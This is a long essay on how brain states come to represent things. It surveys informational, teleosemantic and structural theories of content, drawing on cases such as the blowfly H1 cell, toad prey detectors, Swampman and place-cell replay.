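Experimenters can estimate sensitivity with a decoder. The best decoder for the apple neuron guesses "ripe" when the neuron fires and "unripe" when it does not, and is right for 85 apples in 100, where chance is 50. A more exact method is to have the decoder give probabilities, and to score each trial as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, so that lower scores are better. A decoder that ignores the neuron and always gives a half scores 1 bit a trial. One that gives the correct probabilities averages 0.60 bits, and the reduction of 0.40 out of 1 is the sensitivity. One that always gives 0.7 to the more likely answer averages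 0.70 bits, which would suggest a sensitivity of only 0.30. No decoder can do better on average than the correct probabilities, so on trials not used for fitting, a decoder can underestimate sensitivity but not systematically overestimate it. If a decoder extracts more about colour than about ripeness, the cells may therefore still carry more about ripeness in a form that the decoder misses.

An encoding model instead predicts the response from the feature, as a tuning curve does, so it estimates specificity. Experimenters can test invariance by adding a second feature, such as colour, and checking whether the predictions improve. They often report the proportion of variance that the model explains, which is easier to estimate than entropy but is a different measure. For the apple neuron it is 0.49, while the entropy-based measure is 0.40. Plain correlation can fail altogether, because a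 cell that fired for hard apples and rotten ones but not for ripe ones could carry a lot of information about ripeness and have no correlation with it.

Representational similarity analysis measures how much the pattern of activity across many cells differs between each pair of stimuli, such as each pair from a set of 30 ripe and 30 unripe apples. If ripe and unripe apples produce different patterns, the cells are sensitive to ripeness. If two ripe apples of different colours produce similar patterns, the cells are largely invariant to colour. Experimenters usually average the activity over repeated presentations of each apple. This removes the variation from trial to trial, so the result indicates sensitivity better than specificity.

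### From statistics to content

In *How Neurons Mean* (2000), Chris Eliasmith proposes a rule for getting from such statistics to content. Roughly, the content of a group of cells depends on whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with its activity across all stimulus conditions. A particular burst of firing refers to whichever cause has the highest dependence with it under the conditions of the moment. The activity of H1, the blowfly's motion cell, depends most on horizontal velocity, so its firing means that something is moving at a certain speed. If an experimenter flashes lights one after another and H1 fires as it would for a moving object, the firing refers to the flashes but still means motion, so the fly misrepresents them.

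This differs from Dretske's definition in two ways. It does not require certainty, which neurons rarely provide, and it picks out one cause among the many that a response correlates with. It also makes content something to discover, because experimenters may begin with a guess about what a group of cells represents that can turn out to be wrong when they check the statistics. The strength of the dependence measures how precise the representation is. Eliasmith also recommends working from the response to the stimulus, as when motion is reconstructed from H1's spikes, because an animal has only the response. Bayes' rule relates p(r|s) to p(s|r) if one also knows how common each stimulus and each response is.

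Marius Usher published a similar theory in 2001. Artiga and Sebastián describe its two conditions in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. A brain state represents dogs if dogs are more likely than anything else to produce it, and if a dog is more likely to be present given this state than given any other state. The second condition stops a state that responds to all mammals from representing dogs, even if dogs trigger it more reliably than other mammals do. Oddly, it also means that if a visual area and an auditory area both track the path of the same ball, only the area whose state makes that path more probable can represent it, although the brain seems to benefit from having both.

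### Error

When the walker mistakes a twig for a snake, the brain state still carries information about the twig, because a twig is more likely to be present when that state occurs. Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, because nothing carries the information that there is a snake unless there is one. He explained error by what a state came to carry information about during learning. A child learns to say "bird" from examples and corrections, until some state in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If an aeroplane later produces the same state, the child has a false belief, because the state developed to carry information about birds.

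Eliasmith's theory allows for error without a period of learning, and even for states that are usually wrong. Suppose a bird is easily frightened of cats. A cat is near on 10 occasions in 1,000, and a certain state occurs in the bird on 90 per cent of those occasions and on 20 per cent of the rest. The state then occurs 9 times with a cat and 198 times without one, so about 96 per cent of its occurrences are false alarms. But a cat makes the state more than four times as likely as it is overall, while the absence of a cat makes it slightly less likely. The state therefore depends most on cats, and by Eliasmith's rule it represents them.

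Artiga and Sebastián describe a mistake that this rule cannot accommodate. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. As droneflies become more common, predators have more reason to risk attacking anything that looks like a bee, and real bees may benefit from looking different. A predator's alarm state could then be more likely to occur when the predator sees a dronefly than when it sees a bee. Eliasmith and Usher would both have to conclude that the state represents droneflies. But the predator avoids droneflies, which are good food, and this is hard to explain unless the state represents something that stings.

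They also object that on such theories one could change what an animal's state is about by killing some of the bees. This seems to me less damaging. The number of bees affects how often the alarm is correct, but not how likely the alarm is when a bee is there, and the theories compare this second likelihood between bees and droneflies. The mimicry case doesn't need this objection to show that what best triggers a state need not be what the state is about. Some informational theorists instead accept that the predator represents droneflies.

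### A cow, or a horse on a dark night

The best-known form of the difficulty about error is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Cows cause a person's "cow" state, but so do horses on dark nights. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, this one means "cow or horse on a dark night", and a person who takes a horse for a cow in the dark is not mistaken.

Dretske's definition gives this result directly, because if horses sometimes cause the state, its occurrence makes it certain only that there is a cow or a horse. His later theory uses rewards to narrow the content down, and Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, reconstructs it with a farm example. The state comes to control fetching a milking stool, which is rewarded when there is a cow but not when there is a horse, so the connection between state and act persists because of the cows. The state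 thereby acquires the function of indicating cows, and the next section covers functions as a source of content. Fodor had already objected in 1984 to the idea that learning settles the content. Perhaps no horse came by on a dark night while the person was learning, but if one had, it would have produced the state. It is therefore unclear why the person learned to respond to cows rather than to anything that is either a cow or a horse on a dark night. Rewards answer this only in part, because they distinguish horses from cows only when a horse turns up.

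Fodor proposed his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, refined it in 1990. He argued that horses on dark nights cause the state "cow" only because they are mistaken for cows, so if cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too. But if horses stopped causing it, for instance because the person bought a torch, cows would still do so. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a state means the cause on which the others depend.

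The proposal seems right about the cow and the horse, but it works less well for simple animals. A frog snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets, and it cannot tell them apart. A change in the frog that stopped pellets from setting off its cells would stop flies too, so neither connection depends on the other in the way Fodor's theory requires. Critics also ask why the dependence is asymmetric in people. If the answer is that the state means "cow" and people misapply it to horses, the theory assumes what it set out to explain. Fodor replied that the asymmetry only has to exist, whatever the reason. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that he still fails to give conditions that are both naturalistic and sufficient for content.

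Rupert's reply concerns how to choose between models of behaviour. Suppose someone who has often said "Hi, John" to John now says it to Tom, a stranger. A model on which the relevant state represents "John or Tom" fits this record slightly better than one on which it represents John. But it would probably predict new behaviour worse, because it treats a single slip as a rule, an error statisticians call overfitting. I think the reply works for occasional errors, but not for regular ones. If Tom were John's twin and the person greeted both alike for years, new observations would go on supporting "John or Tom". To prefer "John", one would have to look at what else the person does, such as trying to return John's umbrella to Tom, and whether those actions succeed.

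Eliasmith accepts that some states have disjunctive contents. If a person can tell dogs from cats, then cats in general go with that person's "cat" state, and it is an error when a cat produces the "dog" state in poor light. If the person cannot tell them apart at all, the state covers both, and calling a cat a dog is a mistake only by other people's standards. This view is consistent, but it makes error depend on the animal's ability to tell the stimuli apart, so a frog that always snaps at pellets would never be wrong.

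Philosophers still disagree about how much these efforts achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains blog, recalls a conversation with three people connected with Rutgers, Fodor's university, who took it as accepted wisdom that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. The blogger thought that Dretske, Fodor and others had made important progress.

### The dog or the light from the dog

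A dog affects a brain cell only through light, sound and other stimulation of the sense organs. Pohl and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that information cannot increase along a causal chain. If the dog affects the cell only through an image on the retina, the cell's firing must therefore carry at least as much information about the image as about the dog.

Suppose that a cell fires for 90 per cent of images that look like a face and 20 per cent of other images, and that half of all images look like a face. The cell then carries 0.40 bits about whether an image looks like a face. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the face-like images come from real faces and the rest from masks and dolls, while 10 per cent of the other images come from real faces at awkward angles. The cell then fires for 83 per cent of faces and 27 per cent of other things, and carries only 0.24 bits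 about whether there is a face. If a cell represents whatever its firing depends on most, this one represents a face-like image rather than a face. Artiga and Sebastián add that its firing may depend even more on cells earlier in the visual system, so the theory could imply that a face cell represents activity in another part of the brain.

Eliasmith excludes causes that belong to the brain's own computations. He gives several arguments that a "dog" state represents the dog rather than the light reflected from it. The state does not depend on any particular photons, and the set of all photons that ever bounced off the dog into the person's eye would be a much more complicated candidate than the dog. Dogs can also be heard and smelled. And people treat what they have represented as vicious or friendly, which a set of photons cannot be.

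The argument from the other senses has the most to do with information. Suppose a dog is near half the time, and one can only see it on half of those occasions and only hear it on the rest. A state that occurs exactly when there is a dog then carries 1 bit about the dog but only 0.31 bits about whether there is a dog-like image. The same argument fits the cell that fired for photographs of Halle Berry and for her written name, because the stimuli had Halle Berry in common and not a pattern of light. But the state also carries 1 bit about "dog-like image or bark", so the amount of information doesn't distinguish the dog from the full list of its effects on the senses. To prefer the dog, Eliasmith has to appeal to simplicity or to how the person treats it. A cell early in the visual system has only one route from the world, so in that case the external object loses even its partial advantage.

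Asymmetric dependence has a similar problem. If real cows became invisible, pictures of cows would still cause the "cow" state, whereas cows can cause it by sight only as long as cow-like images do. This suggests that the state means the image. Fodor answered that cows can produce indefinitely many patterns at the senses, and that the state does not depend on any one of them. As with Eliasmith's dog, this rules out each single pattern as the state's meaning but does not rule out the open-ended list of patterns.

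### Which information-carrying states are representations

Information is so common that even a thermostat's metal strip carries information about the temperature of a room. Artiga and Sebastián therefore distinguish the question of why a state represents one thing rather than another from the question of why it represents anything at all, and they argue that informational theories address only the first. William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, raises the related objection that cells that respond to edges may be mere relays in a causal chain, like the thermostat's strip, in which case calling them representations would explain nothing.

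Rupert answers that a construct can help explain things even if its ingredients are common. Electrostatic forces act everywhere, but nobody concludes that DNA is of no special interest to biologists because those forces hold it together. On his account, an information-carrying state is a mental representation if it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour towards what it carries information about, and came to do so through distinctively cognitive processes such as learning. An edge-detecting cell may well meet all these conditions, since seeing edges helps a person put a cup on a table or push the table against a door, whereas a thermostat meets none of them.

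This is a good reply to Ramsey, but it succeeds by adding a requirement beyond carrying information. Under Rupert's conditions, the apple neuron would be a mental representation of ripeness only if its firing helped guide what the person did with apples, no matter how much information it carried.

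## The view that biological function decides what a state represents

Requiring a state to guide behaviour introduces a standard that the state can fail to meet, which statistics cannot supply. Biologists routinely apply such standards when they say that a heart is for pumping blood and that a heart that pumps badly is failing, although nobody designed it. Philosophers call a theory teleosemantic if it derives content from biological functions. The first such theories date from 1984.

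### How a function makes error possible

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Most teleosemantic theorists explain this by looking to history. Pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and breed, so hearts that pumped well spread, while the noise made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the etiological theory of function. Some of its defenders count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers are not for flying, though they descend from wings that were. Learning can also provide functions, since rewards preserve some responses and eliminate others.

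A part keeps its function even when it cannot perform it. A damaged pineal gland that no longer makes the hormone melatonin still has the function of making it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. This holds even when failure is the usual outcome. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without reaching an egg, yet their function is to fertilise eggs.

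Suppose natural selection favoured a mechanism in an animal's brain because it went into a certain state when a predator was near, and the state made the animal flee. If a passing shadow produces the same state, the state is false, because the mechanism has not done what selection favoured it for. Shadows may be the state's most common cause, but they do not explain why the mechanism spread. This is the teleosemantic answer to the disjunction problem, the difficulty of explaining why a "cow" state represents only cows when horses on dark nights also cause it. The same reasoning applies to a predator that avoids both bees and the harmless droneflies that resemble them. Avoidance helped the predator's ancestors because bees sting, so its alarm represents something that stings, no matter how often droneflies set it off.

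Papineau's main example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. He imagines that most eagle calls are false alarms, prompted by clouds or aeroplanes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking up takes 1 unit of effort and that failing to look up when there is an eagle does harm equal to 200 units. If one call in 100 is correct, a monkey that looks up every time uses 100 units of effort and avoids harm equal to 200. The call still means "eagle", since the false alarms bring no benefit and the calls persist because of the true one.

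False beliefs can also lead to success. For example, a thirsty monkey may set off for a stream, falsely believing it has water, and find a pool on the way. Critics of teleosemantics take such cases to show that truth and biological success are different. Papineau replies that the monkey's thirst was satisfied, but the belief did not perform its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, an insect's camouflage does not perform its function if the insect survives only because the camouflage amuses a child, whose laughter scares off a bird.

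### Whose function, and what for

In 1986 Dretske revised his informational theory, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He used ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets to illustrate a difficulty. The magnets draw the bacteria along the earth's magnetic field, down into sediment without oxygen, where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. They seem to have misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is. But one could also say that the magnets have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and that they indicated it correctly.

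Dretske tried to solve this problem by appealing to learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its state cannot have the function of indicating any fixed list of stimuli, so the state must represent the thing itself. Philosophers dispute whether this works. It also seems to leave innate perception without content, and by 1988 Dretske apparently no longer required learning for all content. He still held that content explains an animal's behaviour only if learning has recruited the state to control a movement because of what the state indicates. For example, when a person is rewarded for fetching a milking stool when there is a cow, a state comes to control the fetching because it indicates a cow.

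Ruth Millikan's theory, first set out in 1984, explains a signal's content by what uses the signal as much as by what produces it. When a beaver senses danger it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The slapping beaver is the signal's producer and the divers are its consumers. The habit of diving persisted because it helped beavers on past occasions, and the signal's content is whatever had to be true on those occasions for diving to help in the usual way. There had to be danger, so a splash means danger at that place and time. Unlike Dretske's indicators, the signal does not have to be reliable, as long as it was correct often enough for the consumers to benefit.

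For Millikan, a signal belongs to a system of signals, such as the honeybee's waggle dance. The length and direction of one part of the dance vary with the distance and direction of nectar, and the bees that follow the dance fly accordingly. Past flights succeeded because of a rule connecting every possible dance with a location, so even a dance that no bee has performed before has a content. Inside a single animal, the producer might be its visual system and the consumer the system that controls its limbs. In Papineau's general formulation, if a consumer whose purpose is to achieve E responds to state R with behaviour B, then R represents C, the condition under which B brings about E.

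Karen Neander's theory, from 2013 and 2017, instead focuses on the system that produces the state. A visual system has what she calls a response function if selection favoured it for going into a certain state in response to a certain cause, and the state then represents that cause. For example, if selection favoured going into state R in response to red things, R represents red. The system also responds to the light that red things reflect, so Neander needs a further condition to exclude it. Selection favoured the response to the light as a means of responding to the red thing, and not the other way round.

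Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu (1992) shows how far the two approaches can differ. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state represents the absence of snorf on Millikan's theory and red on Neander's. Pietroski objected to Millikan that a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and that it might not recognise a snorf in front of it. Millikan accepts this consequence and distinguishes the properties that cause a state from those it represents. She argues that a tortoise could not otherwise think of something as food, since nobody can see nutritiousness.

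Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from outcomes, such as an animal's reaching its food, and does not divide the system into producers and consumers. That division fits beavers better than a cortex whose areas mostly send signals in both directions. The animal must be able to achieve the outcome from various inputs and in various circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes just meets it. Evolution, learning or the outcome's own contribution to the animal's survival must also have stabilised the outcome. Finally, the animal must achieve the outcome through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world. These relations can be correlations, or a match between the relations among the states and the relations among things, as in a map. The relations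 that explain how the animal achieves the outcome determine what its states represent.

### Frogs and toads

The standard test case for all these theories comes from an experiment on the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, which carries signals from the retina to the brain. They noted that a frog will starve among food that does not move, but will leap at any small thing that does. They used a magnet to move objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of each frog. One of the four main groups of fibres responded to small dark objects with a curved edge. A fibre in this group with a receptive field about 7 degrees wide did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees across when the square entered the field edge first, but responded well when it entered corner first.

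The experimenters also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's viewpoint, in front of the eye, and the fibres did not respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved over the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. Lettvin and his co-workers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

Jörg-Peter Ewert's laboratory studied common toads in more detail. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) compared the behaviour of 20 toads with the firing of six classes of cell. They used black stripes 2.5 millimetres wide and up to ten times as long. A stripe moving lengthwise, like a worm, made toads turn to catch it. The same stripe moving sideways, an "antiworm", was less effective the longer it was. The experimenters measured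 the preference by dividing the difference between the two responses by their sum, so 30 turns a minute towards the worm and 10 towards the antiworm would score (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5.

All six cell classes followed the toads' behaviour closely when the worm became longer, with correlations of 0.9. For the antiworm, the correlation was 0.8 for the best class in the retina and 0.9 for the T5(2) class in the optic tectum, the midbrain area where most of a frog's or toad's optic nerve ends. Since each curve had only five stripe lengths, this gap is weak evidence that the toad relies on the tectal cells. Recordings from freely moving toads are more convincing. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that a T5(2) cell's firing rose sharply just before a toad turned towards a worm-like stripe. The antiworm produced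 one or two spikes, and the toad did not move. After the experimenters destroyed a nearby region that normally inhibits the tectum, both the cell and the toad stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms, and the toad treated anything that moved as prey.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

On Millikan's theory, the state that makes a frog snap represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it put food in their stomachs. On Neander's theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritiousness, and selection cannot have favoured it for a sensitivity it lacked. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its state is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's. A state can also be false on Neander's theory, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, like Ewert's toads, tries to catch something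 large such as an experimenter's hand.

Other theorists have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar suggests "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez suggests the natural kind that explains why things that look like that are usually nutritious, which would be something like "fly". Shea's theory would probably favour a content closer to food, since snapping at something feeds the toad only if it is food. On Dretske's later theory, a state's content explains behaviour only if learning has recruited the state to control that behaviour. Ewert reports that young toads prefer worm-like shapes as soon as they change from tadpoles, before they have caught anything, so the content of the toad's state would not explain why it snaps. Hand-feeding can weaken a toad's preference for worm-like shapes, however, so the content of a hand-fed toad's state might explain its snapping.

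Ewert's results don't settle the matter. He calls T5(2) cells prey detectors, but by prey he means any shape a toad tries to catch, including a black stripe. One finding makes the disagreement clearer. When a white stripe moved lengthwise across a black background, toads snapped at its trailing end and usually missed. The scene gets darker at the front of a moving black stripe and at the back of a moving white one, and the toad seems to aim for the darkening. The recordings are compatible with two readings of the miss. On the food reading, the toad has misjudged where its prey is. On a reading closer to Neander's, its visual system has correctly located the darkening, and the miss shows only that darkening is an imperfect guide to prey.

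Philosophers also tend to discuss the frog's cells as if they were all one kind, although Lettvin's fibres begin in the retina and Ewert's best candidates are in the tectum. Papineau observes that some consumers use a signal only to build further representations, and that such a signal represents whatever the consumer treats it as indicating, for instance an edge. If so, a retinal fibre could represent a small dark shape while a tectal cell that drives snapping represents food. Neander would then be right about the retina and Millikan about the tectum, but the dispute would continue because Neander would apply her theory to the tectal cell as well.

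Another question is how many of the conditions for success belong in the content. Snapping at a fly helped a frog only if the fly was uninfected and no crow was nearby, and Neander objected in 1995 that Millikan's theory would have to include both conditions. Millikan replied that, for the content to include the food being uninfected, the frog's eye would have to be sensitive to some sign of this, and no such sign reached it. This reply may not exclude enough, because if most flies are healthy, the look of a fly makes healthy food more likely as well as food.

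A similar problem arises because selection can favour a trait for several linked effects at once. A new form of haemoglobin might spread among antelopes because it increases the uptake of oxygen, which lets the animals graze on higher ground, eat better and resist disease. Papineau restricts a part's specific function to the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system, so that a heart's function is to pump and not to keep the animal alive. This rules out survival and breeding as what the frog's state represents, but arguably does not settle whether the state represents the look of the fly or the food.

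In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020), Marc Artiga writes that most philosophers find none of the proposed solutions convincing, and offers his own. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's content really is indeterminate, in the harmless way that "bald" is vague, and that there are good reasons to think human beliefs are not affected. Bergman's response is reasonable if nothing the frog does depends on the difference between food and small dark things. It is harder to accept for an animal that can learn to stop eating one kind of small dark thing after getting sick from it.

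### The image or the object

Millikan's answer to why the frog's state is not about light or the image on its retina is that neither can feed a frog. Neander's answer, that the frog responds to the object by responding to the light, has had more critics. Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong content in some cases, possibly including smell. He proposes to rely on perceptual constancies, the mechanisms that keep a perceived property stable while the stimulation at the sense organ changes. In freely moving toads, Ewert found that retinal cells responded to the size of the image, while tectal cells responded to the size of the object regardless of its distance. A proposal like Schulte's gives good reason to say that the tectal cells are about the object.

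Lance Balthazar's forthcoming *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* uses colour constancy (the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light) and the chemistry of colour to challenge Schulte's extension of Neander's theory.

### Senses that serve the body

All these theories concern which feature of the world a sensory state represents. In 1996 Kathleen Akins questioned whether the function of the senses is to report such features at all. Her main example was temperature. When the skin warms, a warmth receptor's firing rate jumps and then falls back to slightly above its starting level. When the warming ends, the receptor goes silent and then slowly returns to its resting rate. Cold receptors work in a similar way. The same temperature can therefore produce different firing rates, depending on the skin's earlier temperature. If someone holds one hand in hot water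 and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

This would be a serious fault in a thermometer, but Akins argued that it suits an animal, which mostly needs to know whether something is too hot or too cold to keep touching. If the receptors gave an exact reading, the nervous system would need a further step to work that out. She called such receptors narcissistic because their responses concern how things affect the body rather than how things are in themselves. She concluded that the senses often work by feedback rather than by representing anything.

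The physiology does not require that conclusion. A state can represent that the skin is warming dangerously fast, and this content concerns both the skin and the object and can be true or false. A Millikan-style theory predicts this kind of content, because the danger of a burn, rather than a particular temperature such as 52 degrees, made withdrawing the hand useful. When a hand from hot water and a hand from cold water are both put in lukewarm water, one cools and the other warms, and both sets of receptors represent this correctly. Any mistake is in the person's judgement about the water.

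Akins's argument still matters for neuroscience because an experimenter who plots a receptor's firing against temperature and finds a poor fit may be looking for the wrong content. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, make a related point about animals that flee from looming dark shapes. The cells' activity may correspond best to a pattern of light, but that pattern is harmless, and most people assume the animal represents something dangerous. Baker, Lansdell and Kording conclude that neuroscientists need an account of a state's purpose to say when that state misrepresents something.

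### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined such a case in 1987, in which particles come together by chance to form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson would. No selection process shaped Swampman's brain or heart, so on the etiological theory his heart has no function and his thoughts are about nothing, even though Davidson's friends would notice no difference in his conversation.

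Consciousness makes the Swampman case harder for teleosemantic theorists. Many philosophers think that what a person feels at a given moment depends only on that person's body at that moment, which implies that Swampman would have a sensation of red whenever Davidson would. But if something looks red to him, he seems to be in a state about something red. They must therefore say either that experience also depends on history, as Dretske did, or that an experience need not be about anything.

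Neander and Millikan reply that intuitions about Swampman are unreliable. In 1700 it would have seemed possible for water to be something other than H₂O, but it was not, because water is H₂O. Similarly, having content may consist in having a certain history, even if intuitions about Swampman suggest otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau replies that teleosemantics concerns only the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that a theory that allows even the possibility of content without functions has given up on explaining what content is.

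A stronger form of the objection concerns explanation. Swampman could reach for a ball on his first morning and catch it. He would succeed for the same reason Davidson would, because his brain's activity matched the position of the ball. If content is supposed to explain why reaches succeed, then history seems to add nothing to the explanation. A defender can answer that Davidson's history explains why his brain matches the world at all, while Swampman's brain matches it only by an enormous coincidence.

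Some theorists avoid the problem by changing the theory of function. Bence Nanay holds that a part has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever the part's history. Piccinini counts regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction as functions. Critics have attacked Nanay's account in particular. Shea takes a middle position, on which Swampman would have no contents at first but could acquire them once his own behaviour had helped to keep him alive.

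### Contents that no ancestor met

Evolution cannot have selected anyone's brain for thinking about carburettors. Thoughts about tomorrow are a problem for any theory based on causes, since tomorrow has not caused anything yet. Quarks are everywhere, so their presence never made the difference between success and failure for any ancestor.

Millikan argues that a state can represent something new because selection can act on a mechanism whose products are new. When an octopus matches a patch of seabed that no octopus has seen before, its pattern has the function of hiding it there, and that function derives from the function of the mechanism that made the pattern. Similarly, *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes a screwdriver that derives the function of driving one particular screw from its user's intention. A mechanism that evolved for recognising faces can therefore produce a state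 whose function is to recognise someone born last year. Papineau could appeal to composition to explain thoughts that nobody has had before, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia. Simpler beliefs and desires give content to their component concepts, and the concepts combine in new ways.

Derived functions might also explain the content of the few parietal cells in the mouse that reversed their preference for left or right turns. Evolution could not have given a single cell the function of indicating a left turn in a virtual maze, let alone changed that function within a month. But selection could have favoured a mechanism that keeps the cortex coordinated with the areas that read it, and each cell's content would then derive from their current arrangement. Nobody has yet shown that the brain contains such a mechanism.

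No naturalistic theory, teleosemantic or otherwise, yet explains in detail how people think about democracy or quarks, though proposals based on derived functions and composition suggest how an explanation might go.

### Too many representations

Teleosemantics may also attribute content too freely. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations, and Shea's implies that many plants and bacteria do. In 2010 Tyler Burge objected that calling a bacterium's magnet a representation explains nothing beyond what a description of its chemistry and movement already explains. Morgan and Piccinini agree that theories based on information and function apply too widely unless they also require a state to play a certain kind of role inside the organism.

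Artiga accepts the wide application and argues that it has explanatory value. Schulte would restrict the view to sensory systems with constancies, which is also Burge's criterion for genuine perception. Patrick Butlin (2020) would require a consumer in which one process generates behaviour and another adjusts it to the surroundings. The toad arguably meets both conditions. Its tectal cells respond to an object's real size, and the same recognition of prey can lead it to turn, approach or snap, depending on where the prey is. The bacterium meets neither, since its magnet only turns it to face along the field.

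## The view that structure decides what a state represents

According to theories of structural representation, a set of brain states represents something because relations among the states match relations among the parts of that thing. On a road map of France, for example, the dot for Lyon looks like every other dot. It stands for Lyon because of its place among them, below the dot for Paris and above the one for Marseille, with lines to both that match the motorways. Theories based on information or biological function mostly start from a single brain state instead, and explain what it represents by what it indicates or what it is for.

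A map matches a region, in the sense meant here, when each mark that matters corresponds to one place and one relation among the marks corresponds to one relation among the places. For example, if one dot is above another on the page, its town is north of the other town. The two relations need not be of the same kind. Maps of the sea often show deeper water in darker blue, so "darker than" on the paper corresponds to "deeper than" in the sea. A map fails to match if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, or if Rome's dot is above the dot for Paris.

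Maps make error easy to understand, because a map can put Rome in the wrong place. They also suggest how content could explain behaviour, since swapping two towns on a map changes both what it represents and where its user ends up. Artiga (2026) explains that philosophers find this useful because some of their colleagues want to do without representations, and structural representation may pick out processes that would be hard to explain without them.

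### Place cells and replay

The standard example of a map in the brain comes from the rat's hippocampus, where John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in 1971. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, each in its own stretch. The distance between two cells' places is reflected in when the cells fire, not in where they sit in the hippocampus, and neighbouring cells may fire at opposite ends of a room. Cells with overlapping places fire at nearly the same moment, which strengthens the connections between them, so each tends to set off the other. Suppose that of five cells, A often fires together with B, B with C, C with D and D with E, and no other pair does. Their places presumably lie along the track in that order. One can work out the order from the firing alone, though not which end of the track is which.

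While the rat pauses or sleeps, some of these sequences recur, in the same order or in reverse, in bursts of about a tenth of a second, many times faster than during the original run. Physiologists call this replay. It bears on the comparison with maps because people can use a map away from the territory, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip to Tokyo. During replay the rat is not moving through the places that normally make the cells fire, but the order of firing still matches the order of the places.

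In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from many place cells at once while rats searched for chocolate in an open arena with 36 wells. On every other trial the chocolate was in the same "home" well. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a sequence from its current position towards that well. The sequence tended to match the path the rat then took, even from starting points it had not used before. In 2010, Anoopum Gupta and colleagues had found that some sequences joined stretches of a maze into a path the rat had never run.

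Rats also seem to need the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay usually happens. When Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012) used electrical stimulation to interrupt these bursts, their rats made more errors on trips that required them to remember which arm of a maze they had visited last. The same stimulation a fraction of a second later did less harm. But a rat may not be planning when its cells replay a path. In a 2021 experiment by Anna Gillespie and colleagues, replay favoured places where the rat had found rewards before and places it had not visited for a while, and it did not predict the rat's next choice. Perhaps replay helps the rat maintain old memories, in which case the comparison with a traveller consulting a map is only partly right.

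### Lee and Calder's defence

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, argue that such structures are representations, using four conditions taken mainly from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. A structure inside the animal must correspond to something that matters for the animal's task, and that correspondence must guide what the animal does. The animal must also be able to use the structure when the thing itself is not affecting it, and to detect a mismatch, for instance by failing, and then correct the structure. The rat's map plausibly meets all four conditions. Lee and Calder compare calling such a structure a representation to calling the heart a pump, which is reasonable because the heart moves fluid as ordinary pumps do.

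Their account of error distinguishes a map's target, which is what the animal applies the map to, from its content, which is what the map is a map of. Suppose a rat learns one maze and an experimenter then moves it to another. If the rat at first uses the old map, the map's target is the new maze, but its content is the layout of the old one. The map is accurate to the extent that the two layouts agree.

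Daniel Hutto and Miguel Segundo-Ortin object that a likeness can cause success without being true or false of anything. A key fits a lock because their shapes correspond, but nobody thinks the key is about the lock. Lee and Calder reply that a map does more than a key, since it stands in for the territory when the territory is absent, and the user's success depends on how well it does so. Calling the map accurate describes this relation, whether the user is a rat or a tourist. They add that if critics want to reserve the word "content" for whole persons, scientists could speak of "schmontent" and lose nothing that matters to their explanations. This seems a fair defence of the science, but it will not satisfy anyone who, like Mendelovici and Bourget, wants an explanation of aboutness in Brentano's sense.

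Max Bennett and Peter Hacker hold that it makes no sense to say that part of a brain represents anything, because only whole animals represent things. Lee and Calder answer that a property of a whole can also belong to its parts, since a planet and its atoms rotate in the same sense of the word.

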